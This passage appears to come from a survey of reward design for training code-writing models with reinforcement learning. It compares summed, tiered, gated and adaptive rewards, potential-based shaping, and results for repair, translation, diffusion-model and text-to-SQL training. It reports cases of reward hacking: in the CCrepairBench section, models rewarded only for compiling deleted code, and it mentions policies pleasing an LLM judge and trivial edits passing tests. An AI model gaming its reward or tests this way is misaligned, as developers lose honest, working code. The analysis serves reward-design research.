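A fair comparison would start from the same model checkpoint and change only the reward, keeping the tasks, prompts, rollouts and training steps the same. Each trained model would then get the same files, tools, number of attempts and method of choosing a patch. Several training runs per reward would show whether a difference of one or two points is more than chance.

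Comparing the methods on the same tasks measures the quality of the reward, but it removes the main advantage of a reward that doesn't run code, which is that it can use far more tasks. To measure which approach is more useful in practice, a separate comparison could give each method the same budget and let it use every suitable task. The budget would have to cover building environments and running tests for one method, and running the judge for the other.

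The evaluation should also use a measure that was not part of the reward. Masud and colleagues recommend testing each component of a reward against the final goal instead of against the combined reward. Where both tests and a substitute for them are available, they suggest reporting how closely the two agree when ranking the same outputs. For vulnerability repair, the final measure would be whether the exploit fails and the program still works, on projects the model did not see in training.

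## How are the two kinds of reward combined?

Several of the systems described so far mix scores. SeCuRepair averages four similarity measures but gives zero to a patch that doesn't parse, and CodeRL puts compilation and test results on one scale. A mixed reward can rank programs that tests alone would score the same. It also needs a rule for cases where the parts disagree, because the training algorithm receives only one number.

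The simplest rule is to add the parts of the reward. A ladder ranks the checks and rewards a program for the highest one it passes. A gate gives no reward for the other parts until one condition holds. A designer can also change the weights of the parts during training.

### Adding the parts together

PPOCoder uses a sum. Shojaee and colleagues add three scores once the program is complete and subtract the KL penalty at every token:

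reward at the last token = test outcome + syntax-tree match + data-flow match − β × KL penalty

reward at each earlier token = −β × KL penalty

The sum combines an execution reward with two similarity rewards. The execution reward uses CodeRL's grades for test outcomes, which include −0.3 for failing a test and +1 for passing all tests. Each similarity reward ranges from 0 to 1. The coefficient β was 0.05 for the APPS programming problems.

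The three scores have the same weight but different ranges. Passing the tests instead of failing one adds 1.3 to the reward, while the two matches can add up to 2. Suppose one program fails a test but copies most of the reference, so that both matches are 0.9. Another passes every test by a different method, and both its matches are 0.2. Leaving out the KL penalty, they score:

- failing program: −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.5
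- correct program: 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4

The failing program gets the higher reward whenever the sum of its matches exceeds the correct program's by more than 1.3.

Smaller weights on the matches would prevent it. If each match counted for half, together they could add at most 1, less than the 1.3 for passing the tests. The failing program would then get 0.6 and the correct one 1.2.

Even with the right order, the matches can draw a weak policy towards imitation. Suppose the policy can either write a near copy that always fails, which earns 0.6, or try the other method, which earns 1.2 when it works and −0.1 when it fails a test. If the method works one time in five, it earns 0.16 on average, so training would favour the near copy. The method would have to work more than 54% of the time to earn more than the near copy. If the reward depended only on the test outcome, the method would earn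 more at any success rate above zero.

On APPS, Shojaee and colleagues compared PPOCoder with CodeRL, which uses the same four grades without the matches. All three rows in the table show results for the 770-million-parameter CodeT5.

| Training | Solved at first attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.30% | 1.72% | Not given |
| CodeRL | 1.71% | 3.51% | 17.50% |
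| PPOCoder | 1.74% | 3.56% | 17.77% |

On the first attempt, PPOCoder solved one or two more of the 5,000 test problems than CodeRL. It did better on the introductory problems (5.20% against 4.90%) and slightly worse on the interview-level ones (1.00% against 1.06%). Le and colleagues reported 2.20% for CodeRL in their own comparison, so CodeRL's scores differ more between papers than the two methods' scores differ here.

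The gap was wider when Shojaee and colleagues tested the APPS-trained models on the MBPP problems without further training. PPOCoder solved 68.2% of the problems within 80 attempts, and CodeRL solved 63.0%. They attributed this to two things, neither of which involves the matches: CodeRL's token-by-token loss, which encourages memorising, and PPO's steadier updates.

Their ablation, which removes parts of the reward one at a time, is better evidence about the summed reward. The models in the ablation were also trained on APPS and tested on MBPP, and all the trained versions kept the KL penalty.

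| Reward | Compiles | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| Test outcome | 71.2% | 16.4% |
| Test outcome and tree match | 90.2% | 18.3% |
| Test outcome and data-flow match | 75.4% | 21.2% |
| All three | 96.5% | 26.1% |

The test outcome accounts for 13.0 of the 22.7 points gained, and the two matches together account for the other 9.7. Tests decide the last column, so the matches helped the model write programs that pass tests, not just programs that look right. The matches also added more together than the sum of their separate gains, which were 1.9 and 4.8 points.

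The sum probably worked despite its flaw because the success rate on APPS was low. Nearly every program the policy wrote during training failed, and the matches could be used to rank the failures. With so few correct programs, one seldom competed with a near copy. That conflict would be far more common with a stronger policy.

A second ablation, on Java-to-Python translation, used no tests in the reward and measured only how many translations compiled. The starting model's translations compiled 60.6% of the time.

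| Matches in the reward | Without the compiler's result | With the compiler's result |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| Syntax tree | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| Both | 87.9% | 92.1% |

Rewarding matches alone raised the rate by 27 points, even though the reward did not use a compiler. All the reference programs compiled, so a policy that learned to imitate them also learned to write valid code. Adding the compiler's result to the reward raised the rate by another 4 points.

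### Equal weights in a small language

The weights in a sum are a choice, and Peretz and Radinsky (2022), in *What If*, measured what happens when they change. Their model reads a description of a chemical process and a question about it, such as how much product would result if the mixture heated up faster. It then writes a short program that simulates the process, in a small language with variables, loops and conditions. Running the program gives the answer. The reward is:

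reward = w × BLEU + (1 − w) × state match

To compute the state match, the training system runs the new program and the reference program and records every variable's value after each instruction. It then divides the number of steps at which all the values agree by the number of steps in the longer run.

Suppose the reference sets `total` to 0 and then adds 5 three times, producing the values 0, 5, 10 and 15. A program that adds 4 each time produces 0, 4, 8 and 12, so only the first value matches and the state match is 0.25. BLEU stays high because only one token is different.

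The state match is an execution reward, but unlike a set of tests, it needs a reference program. It also penalises some correct answers, such as a program that does two independent calculations in the opposite order to the reference and so has different values partway through.

| Weights | SimQA-v1 | SimQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU only | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| State match only | 83.1% | 81.1% |
| About half each | 88.0% | 84.3% |

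Peretz and Radinsky created the SimQA questions with the help of chemists, and the figures show the share answered correctly. Training with the even mixture produced about 27 more correct answers than training with the state match alone on the first set of 555 questions, and 17 more on the second set of 534. The best weight was about 0.5 for both sets.

The benefit may come from the two scores failing on different programs. A wrong number barely changes the BLEU score, but the state match detects it. The state match gives almost no reward to a program that goes wrong at the start, but BLEU can still rank it against other failures. But the language is small and leaves few ways to write a correct simulation, so similarity to the reference is a better sign of correctness than it would be in Python or Java. The same weights might work less well in those languages.

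The full system's advantage over earlier program-writing models was largest on complicated questions, whose programs need a loop, a condition and more than 15 changes to the variables. It answered 87.0% of these correctly, compared with 81.8% for the best earlier model. On simple questions it did no better (82.3% compared with 82.5%). This pattern fits the idea that checking the variables step by step helps with long calculations, although the models differ in more than their rewards.

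### A ladder of checks

RewardRepair, the repair system of Ye and colleagues, runs its checks in order and stops at the first failure. The result sets a reward R:

| Result | R | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the faulty code unchanged | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Doesn't compile | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Compiles but fails a developer's test | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Passes the developers' tests but fails a generated one | 0.4 | 0.6 |
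| Passes both sets of tests | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The generated tests are meant to catch overfitting patches. A tool writes them from the human-fixed program, so they record how that program behaves on inputs the developers never tested. A patch fails if it behaves differently on any of those inputs.

Training has two phases. In the "syntactic" phase, the model learns from about 3.5 million patches with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The "semantic" phase uses only 123 bugs, because each needs a project that compiles and has tests. In this phase, the reward scales the loss:

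loss = (1 − R) × cross-entropy loss

RewardRepair increases the loss by 20% if a patch doesn't compile, so the model changes more, and reduces it by 60% if the patch passes everything, so the model changes less. Both changes are towards the human patch, whereas the reinforcement learning methods in the rest of this section make the policy's own successful programs more likely. If the model writes a correct patch that uses another method, training still moves it towards the human version, only less strongly. In the Math-11 example, the broken patch would still have the lower loss after scaling, at 0.139 compared with 0.169 for the correct one.

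Ye and colleagues gave the system the location of each bug and let it propose up to 200 patches. They counted a bug as repaired if a patch matched the developers' version or if at least two of the researchers judged it correct.

| Benchmark | Bugs | Repaired after text training | Repaired after both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J 1.2 | 120 | 42 | 45 |
| Defects4J 2.0 | 257 | 40 | 45 |
| Bugs.jar | 490 | 93 | 97 |
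| QuixBugs | 34 | 18 | 20 |
| All | 901 | 193 | 207 |

After the second phase, the model repaired 14 more bugs, which raised the overall repair rate from 21.4% to 23.0%. The gain is small but appears in all four benchmarks. Ye and colleagues argue that it comes from the new loss and not from more data, since 123 bugs are very few compared with 3.5 million patches. Training on the same 123 bugs with R fixed at zero would have tested this directly, but their ablation only compares the model before and after the second phase.

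In a sample of 7,400 patches from each version, the number that added an `if` condition rose from 1,852 to 2,316, and the number of null checks written in Java's short conditional form rose from 0 to 212. But on average, only 45.3% of the 30 most likely patches for each bug compiled, and the most common error was a name that the compiler couldn't find.

A reinforcement learning system could use R directly as its reward. A patch that passes the tests would then always get a higher reward than one that fails, however closely the failing patch resembled the human one.

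### Making one reward a condition for another

C++ programs with compilation errors are a natural case for a gate, because a reward for compiling alone encourages the policy to delete the faulty code. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CCrepairBench*, therefore have a language model judge each repair first. It sorts repairs into genuine fixes, trivial deletions, excessive modifications and invalid fixes, and the reward depends on its verdict:

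- 0 if the judge doesn't call the repair a genuine fix
- 0.5 if the judge calls it genuine but it doesn't compile
- 1 if the judge calls it genuine and it compiles

This method combines a judge reward with a validity reward, and neither involves running the repaired program. The half-reward case is odd because a repair that still has a compilation error can't be a fix, so the judge must have wrongly accepted it.

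Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using GRPO with eight repairs per program. They varied how much of the total reward of 1 came from the judge.

| Training | Judge calls it genuine | Compiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 63.9% |
| Supervised, on about 14,000 repairs | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Gate, 0.5 from the judge | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| 0.9 from the judge | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| 0.1 from the judge | 27.6% | 33.5% |
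| Nothing from the judge | 0.9% | 97.0% |

The last row is a clear case of reward hacking. Nearly every repair compiled, but fewer than one in a hundred was genuine, and 96% of the repairs that compiled had got there by deleting code. (In the published formula, setting the judge's part to zero would close the gate and leave no reward at all, so this version must have rewarded compiling by itself.)

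The result with 0.1 from the judge is harder to explain. Training made the model worse on both measures, even though under the formula a genuine fix that compiled would still have earned the highest reward. The training run may have gone wrong.

A language model also judges which repairs are genuine in the evaluation, so part of the gain could come from learning to produce repairs that the judge accepts, even if they aren't genuine. The compilation rate, which doesn't depend on that judge, rose by 18 points. Results on another task give some further support. After the same training, a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.7% of HumanEval's programming problems, up from 40.2%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, rose only from 54.9% to 56.9%, about the same as with supervised training.

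How much a gate helps depends on the judge's accuracy, because a genuine fix that the judge rejects gets the same zero as a deletion. Sun and colleagues had five experts classify 100 repairs and measured agreement with F1, where 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.602 against the experts' majority view, and the experts scored 0.592 against one another. The judge was therefore about as reliable as an expert, but the experts often disagreed.

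Where tests exist, they can serve as the gate. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, a 2025 method in which a model rates the reasoning the policy writes before its program. The rating counts only if the program passes its tests. Without that condition, the policy could earn a reward for convincing reasoning that led to a wrong program.

A gated bonus also lets the policy learn from an easy task, where every program in a group passes. Suppose the reward is 1 plus the rating, and four correct programs have ratings of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. With tests alone, all four would have an advantage of zero. With the bonus, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. But as with small differences in CodeBLEU, noise in the rating could seriously harm training.

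### Weights that change during training

Fu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *SLMFix*, train a small model to correct programs that larger models have written. The programs are in four specialised languages: Ansible, which configures servers, Bash, SQL and Lean, which is for mathematical proofs. The balance between the two parts of the reward depends on how well the model is doing:

reward = (1 − p) × validity + p × similarity

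Validity is 1 if a static validator accepts the program and 0 otherwise. Similarity compares the program's structure with that of a reference. In Ansible, for example, it is the share of the reference's settings that appear in the program with the same values. The weight p is the share of programs in the current batch that the validator accepts. Validity has a weight of 1 − p, which is 0.8 when 20% of the programs are valid and 0.1 when 90% are.

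Fu and colleagues call the similarity part "semantic", but it compares structures, so both parts are syntactic rewards. Only the SQL validator runs anything, and only to find errors, not to check the query's results. Fu and colleagues argue that specialised languages offer few ways to do a given task, which makes similarity a better guide to correctness than in general-purpose languages. They report more than 75% agreement with testing, but concede that the measure is too strict and misses many correct programs.

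They also "clamp" p at 0.5 to avoid giving validity too much emphasis. That reason suggests a lower limit, so that validity never has more than half the weight. But they also say that early training concentrates on validity, which fits an upper limit better. The choice matters when the two parts disagree. Take an invalid program with a similarity of 0.9 and a valid one with a similarity of 0.3:

| Weight p | Invalid program | Valid program |
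|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

With an upper limit of 0.5, a valid program always gets at least 0.5 and an invalid one at most 0.5, so the case in the second row could never occur. With a lower limit, the invalid program gets a higher reward than the valid one once p passes 0.625. Training would then start to favour some invalid programs, until the pass rate fell and the weight moved back to validity.

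Under GRPO, the weights make a difference only in groups that mix valid and invalid programs. If all the programs in a group are valid, they get the same reward for validity, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of p on the rest of the reward.

Fu and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on Ansible with two small models.

| Reward | Valid, 0.5 billion parameters | Similarity | Valid, 1 billion parameters | Similarity |
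|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 94.3% | 0.346 | 92.8% | 0.356 |
| Validity only | 99.0% | 0.206 | 99.5% | 0.235 |
| Similarity only | 22.5% | 0.405 | 19.6% | 0.360 |

With a reward for validity alone, almost every program passed the validator but did less of what the reference did. With a reward for similarity alone, about four in five programs were invalid. This is good evidence for using both parts, but the ablation has no version with fixed weights, so it doesn't show that changing the weights helped.

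The results also don't show that the corrected programs worked better. When the trained model corrected Ansible programs from GPT-5.4 mini, the share of valid programs rose from 25.0% to 92.5%, but their average similarity to the references fell slightly, from 0.324 to 0.307. Fu and colleagues also ran tests on the SQL queries. The share that passed stayed at 67.6% for GPT-5.4 mini and rose from 53.1% to 54.4% for Granite-3.3, the weakest model. At least 90% of the SQL queries were valid before correction, so the correction had little to improve.

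### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a general rule for adding rewards safely, known as potential-based shaping. It gives each state a number, called its potential. When a model writes code, the state is the task plus the tokens written so far, and the potential could be the unfinished program's similarity to the reference. Each step then earns an added reward:

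added reward = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. PPOCoder sets it to 1, so they count in full. The potential has to be zero once the program is finished. Over a whole program, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the added rewards sum to minus the potential of the starting state. That total is the same for every program written for the task, so it can't change which program is best.

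Suppose the potential starts at zero. It rises to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the policy writes the near copy from the earlier example, then drops to zero at the end. The added rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.9, which sum to zero. For the correct program with the different method, the potential might go to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 before dropping to zero. The added rewards are then 0.1, 0, 0.1 and −0.2, which also sum to zero, so the two programs' total rewards differ only because of their test outcomes.

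A similarity bonus on the final program isn't deducted at the end, so the near copy still gets 0.9 and the correct program still gets 0.2, as with the matches in PPOCoder. The KL penalty isn't potential-based either, but it is meant to change the best policy by keeping it close to the starting model.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward of another form changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a bonus isn't always harmful, though. If PPOCoder's matches counted for half, a correct program would still score highest whenever the policy could write one reliably, and the bonus would only affect which correct program that was. The problem in the earlier example arose because the policy couldn't yet write the correct program reliably.

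Potential-based shaping adds little to standard GRPO, which gives each program a single score. The added rewards have the same total for every rollout of a task, so subtracting the group's mean removes them. They can help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, such as PPO with its critic, because a rise in potential indicates progress before any test has run. The designer still needs a useful score for half-written code, which usually can't run and often doesn't parse.

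### Three programs under three designs

The table shows the rewards for three programs under a sum, a ladder and a gate, with GRPO advantages in brackets. The sum is PPOCoder's, without the KL penalty. The ladder uses RewardRepair's values directly as rewards, and the correct program is assumed to pass the generated tests too. The gate gives 1 plus the average of the two match scores if the program passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

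| Program | Sum | Ladder | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a test, both matches 0.9 | 1.5 (+0.78) | 0.2 (0.00) | 0 (−0.71) |
| Passes every test, both matches 0.2 | 1.4 (+0.63) | 0.6 (+1.22) | 1.2 (+1.41) |
| Doesn't compile, both matches 0.5 | 0.0 (−1.41) | −0.2 (−1.22) | 0 (−0.71) |

With the sum, the near copy gains more than the correct program. The ladder and the gate make only the correct program more likely. Unlike the gate, the ladder also separates the program that compiles from the one that doesn't.

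If the policy hasn't found the correct program, the group contains only the two failures. The sum and the ladder then give +1 to the near copy and −1 to the program that doesn't compile. The gate gives both zero, so the policy learns nothing from such groups, which are common on hard tasks.

The ladder provides no training signal when every program in a group stops at the same check. If all 16 programs compile and fail a test, they all get 0.2, however close each one is to working. The better a policy is at writing code that compiles, the more often this happens on hard tasks. Adding steps for the share of tests passed would recover some of the signal, but it would also bring the drawbacks of partial credit described earlier.

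With the summed reward, the policy can learn from almost any group, but the match scores can offset part of the test result. In the table, the correct program gains a lead of 1.3 by passing the tests but loses 1.4 on the matches, so it ends up 0.1 behind. The sum also keeps pushing the policy towards the reference after its programs pass the tests. If two programs both pass, the sum makes the one with lower match scores less likely, although nothing is wrong with it.

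The gate in the table also has that last problem, because its bonus rewards similarity. A gated bonus makes more sense for a quality that still matters once the program works, such as speed or readability.

Masud and colleagues recommend a correctness filter, a kind of gate, for writing and repairing programs that can run. For code completion and vulnerability repair, where tests are often missing, they recommend putting the rewards on the same scale and then adding them. PPOCoder adds its rewards without rescaling them, so its two match scores can outweigh the tests.

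A designer could also use similarity as the reward only in groups where every program fails, and use tests alone in the other groups. A failing near copy of the reference solution could then never score higher than a correct program from the same group. But on the hardest tasks, the policy would train on similarity alone and might converge on near copies before it found a program that passed.

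## Which reward trains the better model?

The cleanest way to compare two rewards is to train copies of one model on the same tasks and change only the reward. Ouyang and colleagues did this for two models, using five single rewards and several mixtures of them. One of the models, DiffuCoder, scored higher when the reward came from Pylint, a static checker for Python, than when it came from tests. If that result is sound, rewarding clean code can improve a model's problem-solving more than rewarding code that passes tests.

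### Five rewards and two models

DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are both diffusion language models with about 7 billion parameters. Most code models write a program from left to right, one token at a time, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily in order. DiffuCoder comes from Apple and the University of Hong Kong, and Dream-Coder is a separate open project.

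For a diffusion model, the reward scores the finished program, as with any other model. The update is harder because a diffusion model doesn't produce the left-to-right token probabilities that GRPO normally uses. *DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates these probabilities in pairs of passes. The first pass hides some of the program's tokens and the second hides the rest, so every token gets an estimate with part of the program visible. Ouyang and colleagues used the same training software.

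Reinforcement learning started from versions of the two models that had received only supervised training. The tasks came from AceCode, a collection of programming problems with automatically generated tests. For each task, the policy generated ten programs of at most 256 tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training on the hardest tasks.

| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
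|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Parsing | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

DiffuCoder scored highest on all three benchmarks when trained with the Pylint reward. Its lead over the test reward was 13.2 points on HumanEval (about 22 of the 164 problems) but less than one point on the other two. The parsing reward did worst on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, which suggests that valid syntax alone is a poor training target.

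The ranking changes with Dream-Coder. Pylint is still first on HumanEval, but only 1.8 points ahead of tests. On LiveCodeBench, which has the hardest problems, Pylint scores 4.0, about half as much as the format reward, which only checks that the output contains code. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that static checking is not always better.

### Did Pylint help, or did the tests do harm?

A gap in scores between two trained models can mean that one improved or that the other got worse. The score before training would show which happened, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report it.

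Training on the format reward gives a rough estimate of DiffuCoder's starting score on HumanEval, about 65.2. Nearly every rollout soon earned that reward, so the model should have changed little. If the estimate is right, training with Pylint raised the score by about 2 points, or three problems, and training with tests lowered it by about 11. The headline gain from 53.9 with tests to 67.1 with Pylint would then mostly reflect a bad run with tests.

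Published scores for the starting model are consistent with this. Gong and colleagues report 72.0% on HumanEval and 75.1% on MBPP before reinforcement learning, and 73.2% and 78.6% after reinforcement learning on 21,000 hard AceCode tasks with tests. These figures come from a different evaluation, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But they show that training this model on AceCode tests can improve it slightly.

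Ouyang and colleagues attribute the weak result with tests to sparse rewards. In their training runs, the test reward stayed close to zero. But sparse rewards alone don't explain why the model got much worse. Groups in which every program fails cause no update, so a model that almost never succeeds should barely change. Wrong programs that pass weak tests could cause harmful updates, especially on hard tasks. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the quality of the AceCode tests may be uneven, but they didn't check how many of the rewarded programs were correct.

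The paper's introduction calls the test reward binary, with 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, but the formula in the appendix gives the share of tests passed. Under that formula, programs that don't pass every test can still get different scores, so the reward would be less sparse than the introduction suggests.

### How much could be chance?

Each result comes from a single training run. Ouyang and colleagues sampled three programs per problem and say they counted a problem as solved only if all three passed. Their published numbers don't fit that rule. With 164 problems, the HumanEval score could be 53.7% (88 problems) or 54.3% (89), but not 53.9%. Three programs per problem makes 492 programs, and 265 of 492 is 53.9%. Every other HumanEval score in their tables also matches a count out of 492. So the scores are probably ordinary pass rates, which are less strict than the stated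 rule but easier to compare with those in other papers.

The mixtures give a better idea of how much the results vary. All of them include the test reward.

| Added to tests | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Format | 48.0 | 58.9 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 61.6 | 8.7 |
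| Format, parsing | 53.0 | 57.9 | 10.7 | 67.1 | 61.0 | 9.3 |
| Format, parsing, similarity | 49.6 | 55.8 | 8.4 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 9.3 |
| Format, parsing, Pylint | 54.1 | 60.1 | 10.8 | 70.3 | 60.8 | 3.9 |
| All four | 53.9 | 59.3 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 62.0 | 11.1 |

(A chart in the paper labels a sixth mixture, but the detailed results cover only these five.)

Adding other rewards to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score and raised Dream-Coder's in every case, though one of Dream-Coder's gains was only 0.3 points. The total reward rose while the test reward stayed low and noisy, so Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the easy parts of a mixture can dominate training.

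This explanation is doubtful for the format reward because, in GRPO, a reward that every program in a group earns doesn't affect their advantages. Once that happens, training with format and tests should be almost the same as training with tests alone. Yet DiffuCoder lost 5.9 points on HumanEval and 6.0 on LiveCodeBench, while Dream-Coder gained 5.1 on LiveCodeBench. Either the short period before the format reward saturated had a lasting effect, or repeated runs differ by around 5 points anyway. If they do, Pylint's 0.6-point lead on LiveCodeBench is too small to count as evidence, and even the 13-point lead on HumanEval needs a second run to confirm it.

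Dream-Coder's LiveCodeBench scores are also strangely low. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025) reports 21.4% for the finished model, and *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025), a separate evaluation, reports 19.6%, but none of the versions that Ouyang and colleagues trained scored above 11.1%. In the separate evaluation, Dream-Coder scored about twice as high as DiffuCoder, which got 9.1%, but in Ouyang and colleagues' tests it usually scored lower than DiffuCoder. The finished model had more training than their starting version, which may explain part of the gap. Their 256-token limit may also have cut off Dream-Coder's longer answers, in which case this column partly measures how short the answers were.

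### What happens when the tasks get easier?

Ouyang and colleagues also trained on easy and medium tasks, sorted by the pass rates published with AceCode. After training on medium tasks, reward mixtures scored best on MBPP (66.1%) and LiveCodeBench (16.2%). After training on easy tasks, similarity was the best single reward on HumanEval (63.2%), and a mixture scored best on LiveCodeBench (14.4%). They conclude that similarity suits easier tasks and static checking suits harder ones.

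This conclusion depends on picking the winner from about eleven rewards, each with one run, on three benchmarks and at three levels of difficulty. The winners would probably differ from level to level even if all the rewards were equally good. The similarity reward's 63.2% is also lower than the 65.2% DiffuCoder reached on the hard tasks with the format reward, so it may not be an improvement on the starting model.

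A second experiment makes the same tasks easier by giving hints. During training, the policy sees 25%, 50% or 75% of the reference solution and fills in the rest. The hint can be the beginning of the program, randomly chosen tokens, or complete pieces of the syntax tree. Ouyang and colleagues tried all nine combinations of size and type on DiffuCoder, with tests and with Pylint as the reward. The policy gets no hints in the final evaluation.

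| DiffuCoder's score | Tests | Pylint |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, no hints | 53.9 | 67.1 |
| HumanEval, average with hints | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| HumanEval, lowest and highest with hints | 53.3–68.9 | 32.1–68.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, no hints | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, average with hints | 15.6 | 15.3 |

With hints, Pylint's lead disappears. Two very poor runs, in which the hint was a large random selection of tokens, lower its average. But even without those two kinds of hint for either reward, tests are slightly ahead on HumanEval, at 66.4 to 65.3. Ouyang and colleagues describe static checking with hints as generally more effective and robust, which is hard to reconcile with HumanEval scores that range from 32.1 to 68.9. Their best LiveCodeBench score, 16.5, did come from Pylint with syntax-tree hints, but tests with random hints reached 16.3.

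Hints improved the HumanEval score in eight of the nine runs rewarded with tests, but in only four of the nine rewarded with Pylint. This is the best evidence in the study that tests did badly because successes were rare. A policy that has to write only half a program should pass more often. The result also fits the simpler explanation that the one run without hints happened to go badly.

### Databases as a test case

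Text-to-SQL is a useful task for comparing rewards because a query's form and behaviour are both easy to check. The model gets a question in ordinary language and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The training system can parse the query, compare it with a reference query, or run both and compare the tables they return.

Designers disagree about how many of these checks to use. *Reasoning-SQL* (2025) combines several. As *Reward Blindness* (2026) sets out, its reward is a weighted sum of five parts:

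- whether the query returns the right result (an execution reward)
- whether it uses the right tables and columns (a similarity reward)
- how many short runs of tokens it shares with the reference (a similarity reward)
- whether its syntax is valid (a validity reward)
- a language model's rating (a judge reward)

The extra parts were added because the result alone is a sparse signal, a problem *Progress-SQL* (2026) also describes. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) nevertheless rewards only the result, because additional rewards made training unstable, according to *Reward Blindness*. Graph-Reward-SQL compares syntax trees instead of running the query. These projects differ in more than their rewards, so their final scores can't show which reward design is best.

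*Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards based on running the query, with everything else held fixed. One gives 1 if the result matches the reference row by row and 0 otherwise. The other averages three scores: the share of returned columns that belong in the answer, the share of required columns that the query returned, and how closely the number of rows matches the reference.

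In their example, the query returns one column too many and lacks a filter, so it also returns too many rows. Its scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.4, which average 0.63. The result counts for 85% of the total reward and the answer's layout for the other 15%. If the layout is correct, the query gets 0.69 with the graded reward and 0.15 with the binary one.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on about 9,000 questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, with 16 rollouts per question, and tested the models on about 1,530 other questions. "Supervised first" means the model learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning.

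| Model | Before training | Binary result | Graded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 38.2% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 47.6% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| 3 billion, supervised first | 46.0% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| 7 billion, supervised first | 49.4% | 51.6% | 53.7% |

Models trained with the graded reward scored higher in three of the four comparisons, by at most 2.1 points, and tied in the other. Reinforcement learning with the binary reward raised the two original models' scores by 10.3 and 7.6 points, so most of the benefit came from using a reward at all rather than from grading it.

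Papicchio and colleagues conclude that graded rewards are more effective, and the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) cites their work as evidence that such rewards are important for challenging questions. On the 143 questions that BIRD classes as challenging, though, the graded reward scored higher in two comparisons, by 6.3 and 8.4 points, and the binary reward scored higher in the other two, by 2.1 and 3.8 points. This part of the evidence is weak because there are so few questions and only one training run per model.

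The small overall difference makes sense if the binary reward wasn't very sparse here. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model already answered 19.6% of the challenging questions correctly. If each rollout had that chance of success, all 16 rollouts in a group would fail only about 3% of the time. But success rates vary from question to question, so some groups still give the model nothing to learn from.

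Rainone and colleagues trained models to repair Python and found the opposite, that rewarding the fraction of tests passed did worse than rewarding only a full pass. A partly correct table may be a better sign of progress than a partly passed set of tests. If a query returns a table with two of its three columns right, much of the query is probably right too, whereas the `return True` edit in Rainone's triangle task passed most of the tests without any logic.

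Neither version of the reward in *Think2SQL* depends on the query's text, so the experiment tests whether partial credit helps but doesn't compare rewarding form with rewarding behaviour. A later version of *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of a denser reward depends on the model's capacity and on how the training algorithm scales advantages.

### Does the usual advice hold up?

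In their survey, Masud and colleagues advise designers to start with the most faithful check available, which is tests where they exist, and use it as an "anchor" for the reward. Similarity can then make the reward less sparse, but it shouldn't make up for failing the tests. Masud and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and base this advice on other people's results and on what each reward measures.

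Pylint's lead over tests seems to contradict them, but the evidence for that lead is one large gap on one benchmark, and an unusually poor run with tests probably caused part of it. In the survey, Masud and colleagues also suggest basing denser rewards on deterministic tools such as static analysers, since these are harder to game than learned scores.

Adding similarity to other rewards has had mixed results. Ouyang and colleagues tested the effect of adding it to two reward mixtures for each model, one with Pylint and one without. DiffuCoder's scores fell on all three benchmarks with both mixtures, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Without Pylint, Dream-Coder's score rose by 1.5 points on MBPP and 3.8 on HumanEval and stayed the same on LiveCodeBench. With Pylint, its score rose by 1.2 points on MBPP and 7.2 on LiveCodeBench but fell by 3.8 on HumanEval. PPOCoder and Peretz and Radinsky's chemistry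 system, which use ordinary left-to-right models, both did better with similarity added than with an execution reward alone.

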